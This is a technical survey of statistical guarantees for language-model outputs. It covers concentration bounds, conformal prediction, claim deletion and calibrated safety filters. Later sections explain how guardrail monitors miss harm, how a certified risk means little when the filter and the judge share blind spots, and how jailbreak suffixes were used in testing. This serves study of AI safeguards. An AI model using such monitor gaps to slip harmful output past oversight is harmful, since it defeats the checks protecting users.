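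Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, calibrated a monitor both ways. The monitor checks a mathematical solution step by step and raises an alarm when a verifier's score falls below a threshold. The calibration limits false alarms on correct solutions. Both versions stayed within their false-alarm limits, and the one using conformal risk control caught more of the wrong solutions.

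### Hoeffding, Bernstein and betting

For losses that are either 0 or 1, the exact binomial bound is the tightest, and Bates and colleagues recommend always using it. Graded losses, such as the share of a tumour that a program misses, have no single known distribution, so the maker needs an inequality that holds for any distribution of losses between 0 and 1.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest bound:

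average loss + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The added margin depends only on the number of examples and the range of the losses. With 999 examples and δ at 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the bound cannot certify a risk of 1% even if every observed loss is zero. Certifying 1% would take about 15,000 examples with no loss, compared with 300 under the 3/n rule.

The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which *Learn then Test* uses for its p-values, is much better at low risks. It takes the smaller of two probabilities. One comes from a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality, and the other is the binomial probability multiplied by e (about 2.72). In the example with 999 outcomes, each a success or a failure, it allows 3 failures, one fewer than the exact bound.

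Neither bound takes advantage of losses that vary little from case to case. The empirical Bernstein bound does, because its margin includes their observed standard deviation, σ̂:

average loss + σ̂√(2 ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

If σ̂ is 2 percentage points, the margin with 999 examples is about 1.0 point, roughly a quarter of Hoeffding's. The last term makes up 0.86 points of that margin and doesn't shrink with the variance, so the Bernstein bound can be looser than Hoeffding's when samples are small or losses vary widely. In the 1% example, the Bernstein bound allows no failures.

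Waudby-Smith and Ramdas took a different approach in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020). To test whether the risk is at least α, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the losses will be lower than α. After each example the capital is multiplied by

1 + b(α − L),

where L is the loss and b is the stake, which the gambler sets before seeing L. If the true risk is α or more, this factor averages at most 1, so the gambler cannot expect to make money. By a result known as Ville's inequality, the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. A gambler who turns 1 into 20 has therefore refuted the hypothesis at 95% confidence.

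The stake can be as high as 1/(1 − α), since a higher one could leave the gambler in debt. At this maximum, with α = 10%, each zero loss multiplies the capital by 1.11, and 29 in a row bring it above 20. The exact binomial bound also needs 29 examples with zero loss, but a single loss of 1 would bankrupt a gambler who stakes the maximum. A gambler with a smaller stake can survive occasional failures, and a good strategy raises the stake when earlier losses have been low and steady. The Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds correspond to particular betting strategies, according to *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023), which helps explain why a well-chosen strategy can improve on them.

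Bates and colleagues compared the bounds on simulated losses, repeating each setting a million times. The betting bound was the tightest for every distribution of graded losses they tried, and about as tight as Hoeffding–Bentkus for losses of 0 and 1. The usual normal approximation often fell short of the stated confidence when the true risk was small. As a rule of thumb, they suggest about 1,000 calibration examples for a risk limit of 10%, a few thousand for 1% and about 10,000 for 0.1%. With fewer examples, the guarantee still holds, but the system is more cautious than necessary.

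### How much a model must leave unanswered

Even a perfect bound cannot certify a model that is wrong too often, unless the model abstains. Let μ be the base risk, the average loss if the model answers every question. Suppose the maker wants the average loss on the questions the model does answer to be at most α, where α is below μ. If the model declines a share a of all questions, the answered ones contribute at most (1 − a)α to μ. The declined ones contribute at most a, since no loss exceeds 1. Therefore

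μ ≤ (1 − a)α + a, which gives a ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

In June 2026, *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) applied this floor to language models that extract information, answer questions and classify text. On one task, picking out names from text, a model with 72 billion parameters had a base risk of 0.24 and would have to abstain on at least 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%, of inputs to bring the risk down to 0.10. A model with 3 billion parameters had a base risk of 0.42, so its floor for the same target is 35.6%. Only a better model or a less demanding target can lower these figures, regardless of how much calibration data is used or how tight the bound is.

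The floor is slightly lower if the limit applies to harmful answers as a share of all questions, as in the chatbot example for conformal risk control. Then a must be at least μ − α, which is 14% for the larger model.

To reach the floor exactly, the model must decline only questions it would have failed completely, so the score must separate these from the rest. If the score is unrelated to the loss, declining some questions leaves the risk on the others unchanged, and the model can meet the target only by declining everything. Real scores fall between these extremes. The best general-purpose score in Kotte's tests measures how much repeated answers to the same question agree. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it achieved between 0.60 and 0.82 at ranking good outputs above bad ones across the eight datasets.

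Kotte tried to certify 716 configurations at 90% confidence. Each configuration combined a model, a dataset, a score and a target risk of at most 20%.

| Bound | Certified, of 716 | Of the 88 with low variance | Of the other 628 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 51 | 47 | 4 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 72 | 65 | 7 |
| Betting | 80 | 72 | 8 |

A better bound raised the number of certificates by more than half, but almost 90% of configurations still failed. Most of the failures are consistent with the floor, since the average base risk was between 33% and 80% on seven of the eight datasets. The eighth dataset was a task of extracting data into a fixed format. Its base risk was 3%, and the models could often be certified on it without abstaining.

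The search procedure may account for some of the other failures. Kotte used fixed-sequence testing, starting from the strictest threshold, and computed each bound only from the examples that the model would answer at that threshold. At a target of 10%, the Hoeffding bound in this study requires about 150 answered examples, even if none has any loss. The search could start with as few as 20, so it would fail the first test and stop, even though a less strict threshold with more examples might have passed.

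No certified configuration exceeded its target on the test data in the main run. Over five random splits, one of the betting bound's 409 certificates was violated, far below the permitted 10%. However, the limits failed on most transfers to a different dataset. The bounds ranked differently at looser targets. With a target of 30%, Hoeffding certified 42 of 179 configurations, betting 41 and Bernstein 35. Configurations that can be certified only at such targets tend to have highly variable losses, and for these the extra term in the Bernstein bound outweighs its advantage.

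### When a stricter threshold can increase the loss

Developers often want to limit the share of released material that is wrong, but this loss can rise or fall as the threshold for release gets stricter. Suppose a chatbot's answer contains four claims, one of them false, and a filter removes claims with low scores. If a stricter threshold removes one of the true claims, the share of false claims rises from 25% to 33%.

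The last step of the proof for conformal risk control then fails because a stricter threshold no longer guarantees a lower loss, even though λ̂ is still at least as strict as λ*. The average of all n + 1 losses at λ̂ is still at most α, but the maker chose λ̂ by looking at n of those cases, so the remaining case may have a higher loss than the average.

A counterexample from *Conformal Risk Control* shows how large the damage can be. Suppose the strictest threshold always abstains, so it is safe, while every other threshold has a true risk of 20%, with losses independent across thresholds. With 99 calibration examples and a risk limit of 10%, each unsafe threshold has about a 0.27% chance of producing nine or fewer failures, which would satisfy the rule. With 100 unsafe thresholds, the rule usually selects the safe one, and the average risk is 4.7%. With 1,000, at least one unsafe threshold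 nearly always passes by chance, and the average risk is 18.6%.

One repair is to replace each example's loss at a threshold with its highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. The new loss never rises as the threshold gets stricter, so the original proof applies. However, this can make the system far too cautious, because an example's highest loss may occur at a stricter threshold than the one in use. Three papers from 2026 keep the original losses and make other assumptions.

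Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, assume independent examples, a finite list of m thresholds and a strictest threshold whose true risk is at most α. The expected loss of the usual rule is then at most α plus

√(ln(2m)/(2n)) + 1/(2√(2n ln(2m))).

To keep the expected loss below α itself, the maker subtracts this amount from α before calibrating, and the strictest threshold has to meet the lower target. With 100 thresholds, the correction is 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 1.8 points for 10,000. That is tolerable when α is 20%, but when α is 1%, the corrected target is below zero until there are about 32,000 examples. Aldirawi and colleagues also prove that the extra risk of this rule can be as large as a constant times √(ln m/n), so a better proof could improve the formula only by a constant factor.

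*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) relies on stability instead. It compares a rule that chooses the threshold without seeing the new case with a reference rule that sees all n + 1 cases. If the first rule's average loss exceeds the reference rule's by at most β, and the reference rule keeps the risk at or below α − β, then the first rule keeps it at or below α. For losses that only fall as the threshold gets stricter, β is zero, which gives the original theorem.

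β depends on the unknown population, so Angelopoulos estimates it by resampling the calibration data, but leaves a guarantee for that estimate to future work. One test used an image classifier that could abstain, with 1,000 calibration examples and a target accuracy of 90% on the images it classified. The estimate of β was only 0.006. Accuracy was just below 90% without a correction and slightly above 90% with it, while *Learn then Test* was much more conservative.

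*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about limiting how far a new model departs from a trusted one, but it also changes the search for a threshold. Its rule starts at the strictest threshold and moves towards less strict ones, stopping before the adjusted average loss first exceeds α. It therefore can't choose a threshold that looks safe by luck if any stricter one looks unsafe. The paper proves that the expected loss is at most α + Kε, where K bounds how fast each loss can change with the threshold, and ε bounds how far the chosen threshold moves, on average, when one example replaces another.

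They tested the rule on a filter that removes claims from answers to medical questions so that few of the remaining claims are false. Averaged over 25 random splits, the share of false claims stayed at or below the target at every level they tried. The rule also kept at least as many true claims as *Learn then Test* or the repair that uses the highest loss. But the share of false claims jumps whenever the filter removes a claim, whereas the theorem requires it to change smoothly with the threshold. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the rule works in practice than that its guarantee holds. *Learn then Test* kept fewer true claims, but its guarantee needs no assumption about smoothness or stability.

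## What does conformal prediction promise about a model's answers?

Split conformal prediction scores every possible diagnosis and lists those that pass a threshold. A language model has too many possible answers for this. Even if a program could score them all, the list would be useless, because a correct answer can be reworded in countless ways, and some of those rewordings differ from a wrong answer by only a word. One alternative is to sample a few answers, using a calibrated rule for when to stop, so that the set probably contains an acceptable one. Another is to take a single answer and delete its doubtful parts until the rest is probably correct.

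### Sampling until the set contains a good answer

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build up a set of answers to each prompt in three steps:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Discard the answer if its quality score is too low or if it overlaps too much with an answer already in the set. Otherwise, add it to the set.
3. Estimate how likely the set is to contain an acceptable answer. Stop if this confidence score is high enough or after 20 draws. Otherwise, return to step 1.

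The quality score is the probability the model assigns to the answer, adjusted for length. The confidence score can be the maximum or the sum of the quality scores in the set. The procedure calibrates three thresholds, for quality, overlap and confidence.

The calibration has to make it unlikely that every draw fails. In a simplified case where each draw independently has a 30% chance of being acceptable, k draws all fail with probability 0.7^k, and seven draws bring this below 10%. In practice, the chance that a draw is acceptable is unknown and varies from prompt to prompt.

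The maker therefore needs calibration prompts and a test of whether an answer is good enough, such as a comparison with an expert's answer. For any combination of thresholds, the loss on a prompt is 1 if the final set contains no acceptable answer and 0 otherwise. *Learn then Test* can certify combinations whose failure rate is at most α. To avoid a large correction for trying many combinations, Quach and colleagues rank the promising ones using part of the calibration data, then run fixed-sequence testing on the remaining data. From the combinations that pass, they choose one that produces small sets and wastes few draws.

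With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, at least a fraction 1 − α of future prompts get a set of answers that contains an acceptable one. Quach and colleagues tested this guarantee on three tasks.

| Task | An answer is acceptable if |
|---|---|
| Reports on chest X-rays | An automatic labeller assigns it the same 14 labels as a radiologist's report |
| News summaries | Its word overlap with a human summary is at least 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
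| Trivia questions | It exactly matches a reference answer, apart from articles, capitals and punctuation |

Over 100 trials, the average failure rate was often close to the target and never above it. On the trivia questions, the rules that used the model's probabilities produced sets that were, averaged over the targets, less than half the size of those from drawing a fixed number of answers. On the two tasks with longer texts, a fixed number of draws gave sets of comparable size, but stopping once the best answer scored high enough still tended to waste fewer draws.

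The guarantee still holds if the test is too strict, because any answer in the set that passes the test is also acceptable by the true standard. Exact matching is probably too strict, since it rejects correct answers that are worded differently. Word overlap can be too lenient and accept a summary that gets an important fact wrong.

### When no draw is good enough

For some prompts, a model may produce no acceptable answer even in 1,000 draws. The failure rate can't fall below the share of prompts on which every permitted draw fails. If a user sets α below that share, Quach and colleagues' procedure returns no valid combination of thresholds.

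Some other methods avoid the issue by assuming that the model can answer every calibration question. *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) compares its method with one of these, TRON. With the model OpenChat-3.5, TRON left more than 6% of trivia questions without an acceptable answer, against a target of 3%.

SAFER counts a question that the model can't answer as a failure. For each number of draws s, up to a cap, it counts the calibration questions with no acceptable answer among the first s draws and computes the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure rate. The smallest s with a bound of at most α becomes the budget for every future question. With 1,000 calibration questions and both α and δ at 5%, the bound stays within α for up to 38 failures. If the count first drops to 38 after nine draws, the budget is nine draws per question.

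Trying one budget after another needs no correction. An extra draw can't remove an acceptable answer from the set, so the failure rate never rises as the budget s grows. The argument that Bates and colleagues used for increasingly strict thresholds also applies here.

If the bound is still above α at the cap, SAFER answers no questions at that α, even easy ones. The user then has to accept a higher α, raise the cap or find a better model. Raising the cap helps only up to a point. When asked about a passage of text, Qwen2.5-7B had no acceptable answer for 37% of questions after one draw and about 22% after 19, by which point the rate had almost stopped falling. That model cannot meet a 10% target on those questions, regardless of how much calibration data there is.

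Nine answers are a lot to read, so SAFER then removes those to which the model gave a low probability. It sets this second threshold by conformal risk control, using only calibration questions with at least one acceptable answer in the set. The filter may remove every acceptable answer for at most a share β of such questions. The total failure rate is then at most

α + (1 − α)β,

or 14.5% if α is 5% and β is 10%. With these settings, Llama-3.1-8B failed on an average of 13.2% of trivia questions. Filtering with β at 10% reduced its average set from 7.9 answers to 5.5.

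Wang and colleagues claim that the combined limit holds with 95% confidence over calibration sets. Their proof doesn't support that, because conformal risk control limits the filter's failures only on average over those sets. The 13.2% failure rate had a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points between runs. Some of that spread comes from the limited number of test questions, but a fair number of runs probably exceeded 14.5%.

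### One good answer among several

A set that contains an acceptable answer may also contain dangerous ones. Quach and colleagues illustrate their method with three sampled reports on one X-ray. One wrongly describes fluid in the lungs, another wrongly describes congestion, and the third is correct. The guarantee is met if the set contains the correct report, even if it also contains the other two.

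Drawing more answers raises the chance of getting an acceptable one, but also the chance of getting a harmful one. Suppose each draw is acceptable with probability 30% and harmful with probability 5%. Seven independent draws include at least one acceptable answer 92% of the time and at least one harmful answer 30% of the time. The quality threshold may remove some of the harmful answers, but the calibration doesn't limit how many remain.

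Someone also has to choose an answer from the set. If every set has five answers, and 90% of the sets contain exactly one acceptable answer while the rest contain none, a person who picks at random gets an acceptable answer 18% of the time. A radiologist can compare five draft reports with the image and recognise the right one, but a patient who sees five different doses has no similar way to tell which is right.

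Quach and colleagues therefore added a second calibration, which selects individual sentences from the sampled texts. For at least 1 − α of prompts, every selected sentence is correct, again for all but a share δ of calibration sets. This is much closer to a safety guarantee because it covers every selected sentence. The weak point in their experiment is the test of correctness, which counted a sentence from an X-ray report as correct if its word overlap with any sentence in the radiologist's report was at least 0.4. "There is pulmonary edema" would pass if the radiologist had written "There is no pulmonary edema", because the overlap is at least 0.8.

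### Deleting the doubtful claims

In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) give the user one answer and make it less specific until it is probably correct. For example, the full answer to where Abraham Lincoln was born is Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. The answer "Kentucky" is less specific but still correct, because the full answer implies it. They treat each answer as the set of all statements that imply it. The answer is correct exactly when this set contains the truth, so a guarantee that the set contains the truth also guarantees that the answer is correct. A vaguer answer has a larger set. An empty answer makes no claim, so every statement implies it and it always counts as correct.

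In practice, a program splits the answer into separate claims. For example, a chatbot's answer about ibuprofen might contain five. The program gives each claim a confidence score, deletes those that score at or below a threshold and merges the rest into a new text.

| Claim | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| It reduces fever | 0.95 | Yes |
| It can irritate the stomach | 0.90 | Yes |
| It works in much the same way as naproxen | 0.70 | Yes |
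| It is safe throughout pregnancy | 0.60 | No |
| It can harm people with kidney disease | 0.40 | Yes |

The highest-scoring false claim has a score of 0.60, so deleting every claim that scores 0.60 or less leaves only correct ones. Any lower threshold would keep that false claim. We call 0.60 the critical threshold of this answer. An answer with no false claims has a critical threshold of zero.

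Computing an answer's critical threshold requires knowing which of its claims are false. People have checked the claims in the calibration answers, so the program can compute critical thresholds for those but not for a new answer. With 99 calibration answers and α at 10%, it uses the 90th smallest critical threshold as the threshold for future answers. By the same rank argument as for the lists of diagnoses, a new answer's critical threshold is no higher than this with probability at least 90%, in which case the shortened answer contains no false claim.

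Suppose the 90th smallest critical threshold is 0.75. The program keeps the claims about fever and the stomach. It deletes the false claim about pregnancy and two correct claims. If the false claim had scored 0.80, it would have stayed in the answer. The calibration limits such failures to 10% of answers on average. With α at 20%, the threshold might be 0.65, and the program would also keep the comparison with naproxen.

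The guarantee applies to whole answers, so a single false claim among 20 makes an answer a failure. A stricter threshold only deletes claims, so it can't turn a success into a failure, though it can raise the share of false claims by deleting true ones.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 prompts from each of three collections. They checked the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' earlier labels, and they counted subjective claims as correct. The best practical way to score a claim was to sample five more answers to the same prompt and count how many supported it.

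| Prompts | Answers with no false claim before deletion | After deletion | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | About 25% | About 80% | About half |
| Questions from Google searches | About 78% | About 93% | About a quarter |
| Mathematics problems | About 75% | About 90% | About a tenth |

When Mohri and Hashimoto split each collection in half at random 1,000 times, average correctness stayed close to the target. But with only 25 answers for calibration and 25 for testing, correctness in individual splits varied, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

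The amount of an answer that remains varies widely around these averages. GPT-4's biography of the journalist Michael Valpy lost its false claims and was still a useful paragraph. Its biography of the Venezuelan athlete Roxana Diaz shrank to the statement that she had represented her country in international competitions, including the World Championships. Its biography of Luis Guillermo Rivera, another athlete, was removed entirely, and the user got a recommendation to try a search engine.

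### What deletion leaves out

The ibuprofen answer still counts as correct without its warning about kidney disease, because the guarantee covers only the claims that remain. Deleting claims can't repair an omission and may create new ones. Shortening an answer therefore doesn't necessarily make it safer, since most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in medical advice were omissions.

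Merging the claims could also introduce errors. Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 turn the surviving claims back into prose, and their shortcut of checking each claim only once assumes that this step neither adds nor drops a claim. They told GPT-4 to do neither, but a model that invents facts in its first answer could also invent one while merging the claims. Users could check for such changes if they were shown the list of claims alongside the prose.

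The guarantee is also an average over prompts, so it can hold overall and still fail for questions about rare diseases. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès proposed two refinements in *Large Language Model Validity via Enhanced Conformal Prediction Methods* (2024). The first adapts the threshold to features of the prompt, such as its subject, so that the guarantee can hold within groups the maker chose in advance. The second lets the stated probability of correctness vary between answers. An answer that would lose most of its claims at 90% can keep more of them with a weaker guarantee, which the user sees.

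### Empty answers and mismatched calibration data

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (March 2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues tested claim deletion on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model receives a reference text along with the question. They always gave the model a relevant reference, so their results don't include the errors of a real search. Like Mohri and Hashimoto, they used biographies, mathematics problems and search questions, but with more prompts and with open models of many sizes.

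Chen and colleagues mainly criticize how researchers measure success. An empty answer counts as correct, so a filter can reach a target of 90% by deleting everything from the difficult answers. If 90 of 100 outputs contain no false claim but 40 are empty, only 50 of the 60 non-empty outputs are correct, or 83%. They therefore also report the share of outputs that are not empty, the share of non-empty outputs that are correct, and the share that still contain enough correct information to answer the question.

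At high targets, every scoring method the paper compared on the biographies kept only a limited share of the correct claims, and many outputs were empty or contained too little to be useful. Using a larger scoring model did not reliably help. Larger Llama models kept more correct claims than smaller ones, but the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) sometimes did better than larger ones. On the biographies, a small model trained only to judge whether one text supports another matched or beat language models that rated their confidence in each claim. By the paper's estimates, the small model needs about a thirtieth of the computation of gpt-oss-20b, one of those language models. On the mathematics problems, scoring with the language models' confidence ratings kept more correct claims than scoring with the small model.

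An automatic judge, GPT-5-nano, supplied the labels in these tests. On 200 claims from the biographies, it agreed with each of two graduate students about 77% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 73% of the time. Chen and colleagues take this as support for the judge, since it does as well as a person. But the students' disagreement also shows how uncertain the labels are. If disagreements were independent from claim to claim, the two students would agree on all five claims in an answer only 21% of the time. A guarantee that 90% of answers contain no false claim therefore depends heavily on whose labels the maker uses.

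Chen and colleagues also tested a threshold calibrated on one model's answers on those of another. They set it using the GPT-4 answers that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled, then applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B. The share of correct outputs could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was largest in mathematics. Some scores based on textual support appeared to hold up, but only because the filter deleted far more of the correct claims. Even these scores did not hold up consistently when other models replaced Qwen3-4B. A maker who switches to a new model therefore needs new calibration answers, even if the users and their questions stay the same.

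In another test, they replaced some of the correct claims with plausible false ones written by GPT-5-nano. Correctness fell sharply as the share of planted claims rose. In mathematics, replacing 10% of the correct claims was enough to cause a rapid drop. The guarantee fails here because the test answers no longer resemble the calibration answers. When they planted false claims in the calibration answers too, with a share of 25% in both sets, correctness returned to the target, but far more outputs were empty. The scores could not separate the planted claims from the correct ones, so the threshold had to rise until it removed both.

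### Calibrating which answers the model gives

Deleting claims from an answer works poorly when the claims depend on one another. For example, a proof with a missing step is incomplete even if every remaining step is correct. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson et al., June 2026) proposes leaving answers intact and changing how often the model gives each one.

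Their method scores an answer as a whole. Another model rates its confidence that each claim is correct, assuming that all earlier claims are, and the program multiplies the ratings. If the scores in the ibuprofen table were ratings of this kind, the answer would score

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.14.

With a threshold of 0.5, the program rejects this entire answer and looks for another that passes. An answer with only the first three claims would score 0.60. The answers that pass keep the same relative probabilities they had in the original model. Statisticians call such an updated distribution a posterior, which explains the title.

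For some prompts, no answer passes. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore add a fixed refusal that always passes and always counts as correct, and give it a small weight w before any filtering. If a share Z of the model's answers to a prompt pass the threshold, the probability of a refusal is

w/(w + (1 − w)Z).

With w at 10%, as in their experiments, the system refuses 10% of the time if every answer passes, 18% if half pass, 69% if one in 20 passes, and always if none pass. It therefore refuses most often on prompts the model handles badly, although it still refuses even the easiest prompt one time in ten.

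To calibrate the threshold, Emmenegger and colleagues draw 20 answers from the original model for each calibration prompt, score them and label each as correct or not. They can then calculate what the system's error rate on that prompt would be at any threshold, without drawing new answers for each one. If 10 of the 20 answers pass and two of those are wrong, the error rate is

(0.9 × 2/20)/(0.1 + 0.9 × 10/20) = 16%.

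This rate can rise as the threshold gets stricter. If the next threshold removes six correct answers and neither of the wrong ones, the rate becomes 32%. For each threshold, the researchers therefore apply conformal risk control to the highest rate found at that threshold or any stricter one. This adjustment had little effect here, and the observed error rates stayed close to the targets.

On average over calibration sets, prompts and answers, the system is guaranteed to give an answer with a false claim at most a fraction α of the time. For a finite number of draws, this guarantee applies to a system that also samples 20 answers to each new prompt and chooses among the refusal and the answers that pass. If the system uses another method to sample from the model's full distribution of passing answers, the guarantee holds only in the limit of many draws per calibration prompt. Each response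 therefore requires generating and scoring 20 answers, unless someone finds a more efficient sampler.

Emmenegger and colleagues compared their method with deletion on 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems. They used a simplified form of deletion that treats each sentence as a claim and doesn't rewrite the remaining text. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the answers, GPT-4o scored the claims and GPT-5.4 labelled them. Both methods met their targets on the biographies.

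In mathematics, posterior sampling was much more useful than deletion. Once the target for correctness reached 60%, deletion left very many solutions incomplete. Posterior sampling left fewer incomplete, even though every refusal counted as an incomplete solution. Among the solutions it gave, the share that were complete and reached the right result rose with the target.

The results on biographies were less favourable to posterior sampling. GPT-5.4 rated each biography for completeness, fluency and helpfulness. When refusals were excluded, posterior sampling's ratings fell less than deletion's as the target rose, mainly because its biographies were more complete and helpful. Including refusals gave deletion the higher average, because GPT-5.4 rated a heavily shortened biography above a refusal. Real users might disagree, and the researchers had no human ratings to compare with GPT-5.4's.

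Among the biographies the system wrote, the share with no false claim was slightly lower than with deletion. The guarantee permits this because refusals count as correct. A stricter threshold can't produce a correct biography of someone the model knows little about, so the only way to reduce the error rate for such people is to refuse more often.

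## What does a calibrated safety filter promise?

A developer can put a filter between the model and the user instead of changing what the model writes. The filter is usually a classifier that gives each answer a harm score, and the system replaces any answer that scores above a threshold with a refusal.

Conformal risk control can set this threshold. With 999 labelled answers and a limit of 1%, the maker picks the least strict threshold that lets through at most nine harmful answers.

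The choice of threshold doesn't depend on the harmless answers. If only nine of the 999 answers are harmful, the rule allows a threshold that blocks nothing. If 200 are harmful, the filter has to block at least 191 of them, and with a poor classifier that may be possible only by blocking most of the harmless answers too.

### Harm per prompt and harm per answer

The 1% limit applies to all prompts and counts refusals as safe, so the harmful share of the answers given can be much higher. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, writes that share as a ratio:

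harmful share of the answers given = (share of prompts that end in a harmful answer) / (share of prompts answered).

If the chatbot answers one prompt in ten, a 1% bound on harmful answers per prompt allows 10% of the answers to be harmful.

A stricter threshold can raise the share of answers that are harmful by blocking mainly harmless ones, so the usual proof for conformal risk control doesn't cover this share. *Learn then Test* covers it, provided that the maker computes each bound only from the calibration prompts that the system would answer. By the 3/n rule, certifying that at most 1% of answers are harmful, at 95% confidence, takes at least 300 such prompts, all with harmless answers. A chatbot that answers one prompt in ten needs about 3,000 calibration prompts to get 300 answers.

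Mohandas limits the harm per answer for each prompt separately. A program draws answers one at a time, a verifier checks each, and the program updates upper and lower bounds on the prompt's failure rate. The bounds remain valid even though the program checks them after every draw. Once the upper bound falls to the limit, the program gives the user the next answer it draws. If the lower bound rises above the limit, or the draws run out, it abstains. Strict limits require many draws. With a limit of 1% and 95% confidence, the upper bound takes about 32,000 draws to reach the limit even if none of them fail.

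The 95% confidence limits how often the program approves a prompt that is too risky, but not the share of approved prompts that are too risky. If 95 of 100 prompts are too risky, and the program approves one in 20 of those along with the other five prompts, about half of the prompts it approves are too risky.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

A filter that reads only finished answers wastes work when the first sentence is already harmful. Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, instead check the text while the model is writing it:

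1. The model writes until a full stop or line break becomes likely as the next token, which marks the end of a claim. A minimum length prevents very short claims.
2. A guardrail model, which is a classifier for harmful text, scores everything written so far. The claim stays if the score for "safe" exceeds the score for every category of harm by a set margin.
3. Otherwise, the program deletes the claim, returns to the end of the previous one and lets the model try again.
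4. After too many failed attempts, the program disturbs the model's stored internal state, for example with random noise, so that further attempts vary more.

Kang and colleagues certify the system by running it on calibration prompts and recording a risk for each answer, defined as one minus the guardrail's score for "safe". They then apply the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound to the average risk. To find which margins and other settings meet a chosen risk limit, they test each one and correct for the number of tests, as in *Learn then Test*.

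As worded, their theorem bounds the risk of each answer with probability 1 − δ, but the proof supports only a bound on the average risk. Suppose one answer in ten has a risk of 1 and the rest have a risk of 0. With enough calibration prompts, the bound will be slightly above 0.1, and 10% of answers will exceed it, even if δ is 5%.

Kang and colleagues also try to prove that deleting single claims leaves the accepted answers with the same relative probabilities as discarding rejected answers whole. This is false in general. They overlook that retrying raises the probability of each acceptable claim, and raises it most where acceptable claims are rare. Suppose the model opens with sentence A or sentence B equally often, and the guardrail accepts every continuation of A but only one in 100 continuations of B. If the program discarded rejected answers whole, B would open about 1% of the answers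 it released. If it deletes single claims instead, it keeps B and retries the next claim until one passes, so B opens half of the released answers. Harm that the guardrail misses is probably more common after B, so deleting single claims could make the released answers more dangerous. This doesn't affect the bound on average risk, which comes from running the system as it is.

Kang and colleagues took harmful requests from two similar collections, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, and added strings of characters optimised to defeat the safety training of two Llama models. Claim-by-claim checking had the lowest average risk of the six methods they compared, and the certified bounds were close to the observed averages. With a risk limit of 0.10, every certified setting had an observed risk below the limit. Claim-by-claim checking took about seven seconds per answer, or less than five if the program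 stored the guardrail's calculations for claims it had already approved. Generating ten answers and picking the safest took more than 40 seconds.

### When the filter is also the judge

All of these risks are scores from the same guardrail that is used to filter the claims. If the guardrail fails to detect a kind of harm, that harm passes the filter and adds almost nothing to the certified risk. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the quality and coverage of the classifier.

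A simple correction shows how much this can matter. Let t be the true share of prompts that end in a harmful answer, and let c be the share of those harmful answers that the judge flags. The judge then flags an answer on at least c·t of all prompts, since false alarms can only add to the total. If the certified rate is α,

c·t ≤ α, and therefore t ≤ α/c.

| Share of released harmful answers that the judge flags (c) | True rate allowed by a certified 1% |
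|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 80% | 1.25% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 100% |

The value of c may be much lower than the judge's usual catch rate (the TPR in the equation from *Noisy but Valid*), because the filter has already removed the harmful answers that are easiest to recognise. Suppose the filter misses 10% of harmful answers and the judge, tested alone, misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, c is 80%. If the judge misses everything that the filter misses, c is zero and the certified rate puts no limit on the true rate.

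When the filter and the judge are the same model with the same threshold, c is exactly zero, because every released answer has already passed. C-SafeGen averages scores instead of counting verdicts, so its c is the average risk score of the harmful answers it releases. If a guardrail has only two categories, "safe" and "unsafe", whose scores add up to 1, then with a margin of 0.8, text passes only if its "unsafe" score is below 0.1. That puts c below 10%, so a certified risk of 1% allows a true rate of 10% or more. A wider margin makes c even smaller. Kang and colleagues found that wider margins lowered the measured risk, but some of that decline comes from how they measured it.

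To estimate c, people have to label a random sample of released answers. If they find 30 harmful ones and the judge had flagged 24 of them, the estimate is 80%, but the 95% lower bound from the Clopper–Pearson method is only 64%. A certified rate of 1% then means a true rate of at most 1.6%, and the combined confidence drops to 90% if the certificate also had 95% confidence. However, if 1% of released answers are harmful, finding 30 takes about 3,000 labels. With those labels alone, the maker could bound the rate of harmful answers at about 1.4%. The judge is therefore most useful when the maker can reuse one estimate of c for many tests, which assumes that c doesn't change between them.

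### Raising an alarm during a conversation

Schirmer and colleagues (July 2026) measured how much harm such a judge catches in their online monitor. They monitored mathematical solutions and also conversations in which people hired to provoke harmful output talked to a language model. Llama Guard, a widely used guardrail model, was the verifier and scored each conversation up to the current turn. False alarms again stayed within their limit, but the monitor caught less than 80% of the harmful conversations. On FineHarm, a collection of single responses, the monitor used a small classifier trained on that collection and caught almost all the harmful responses.

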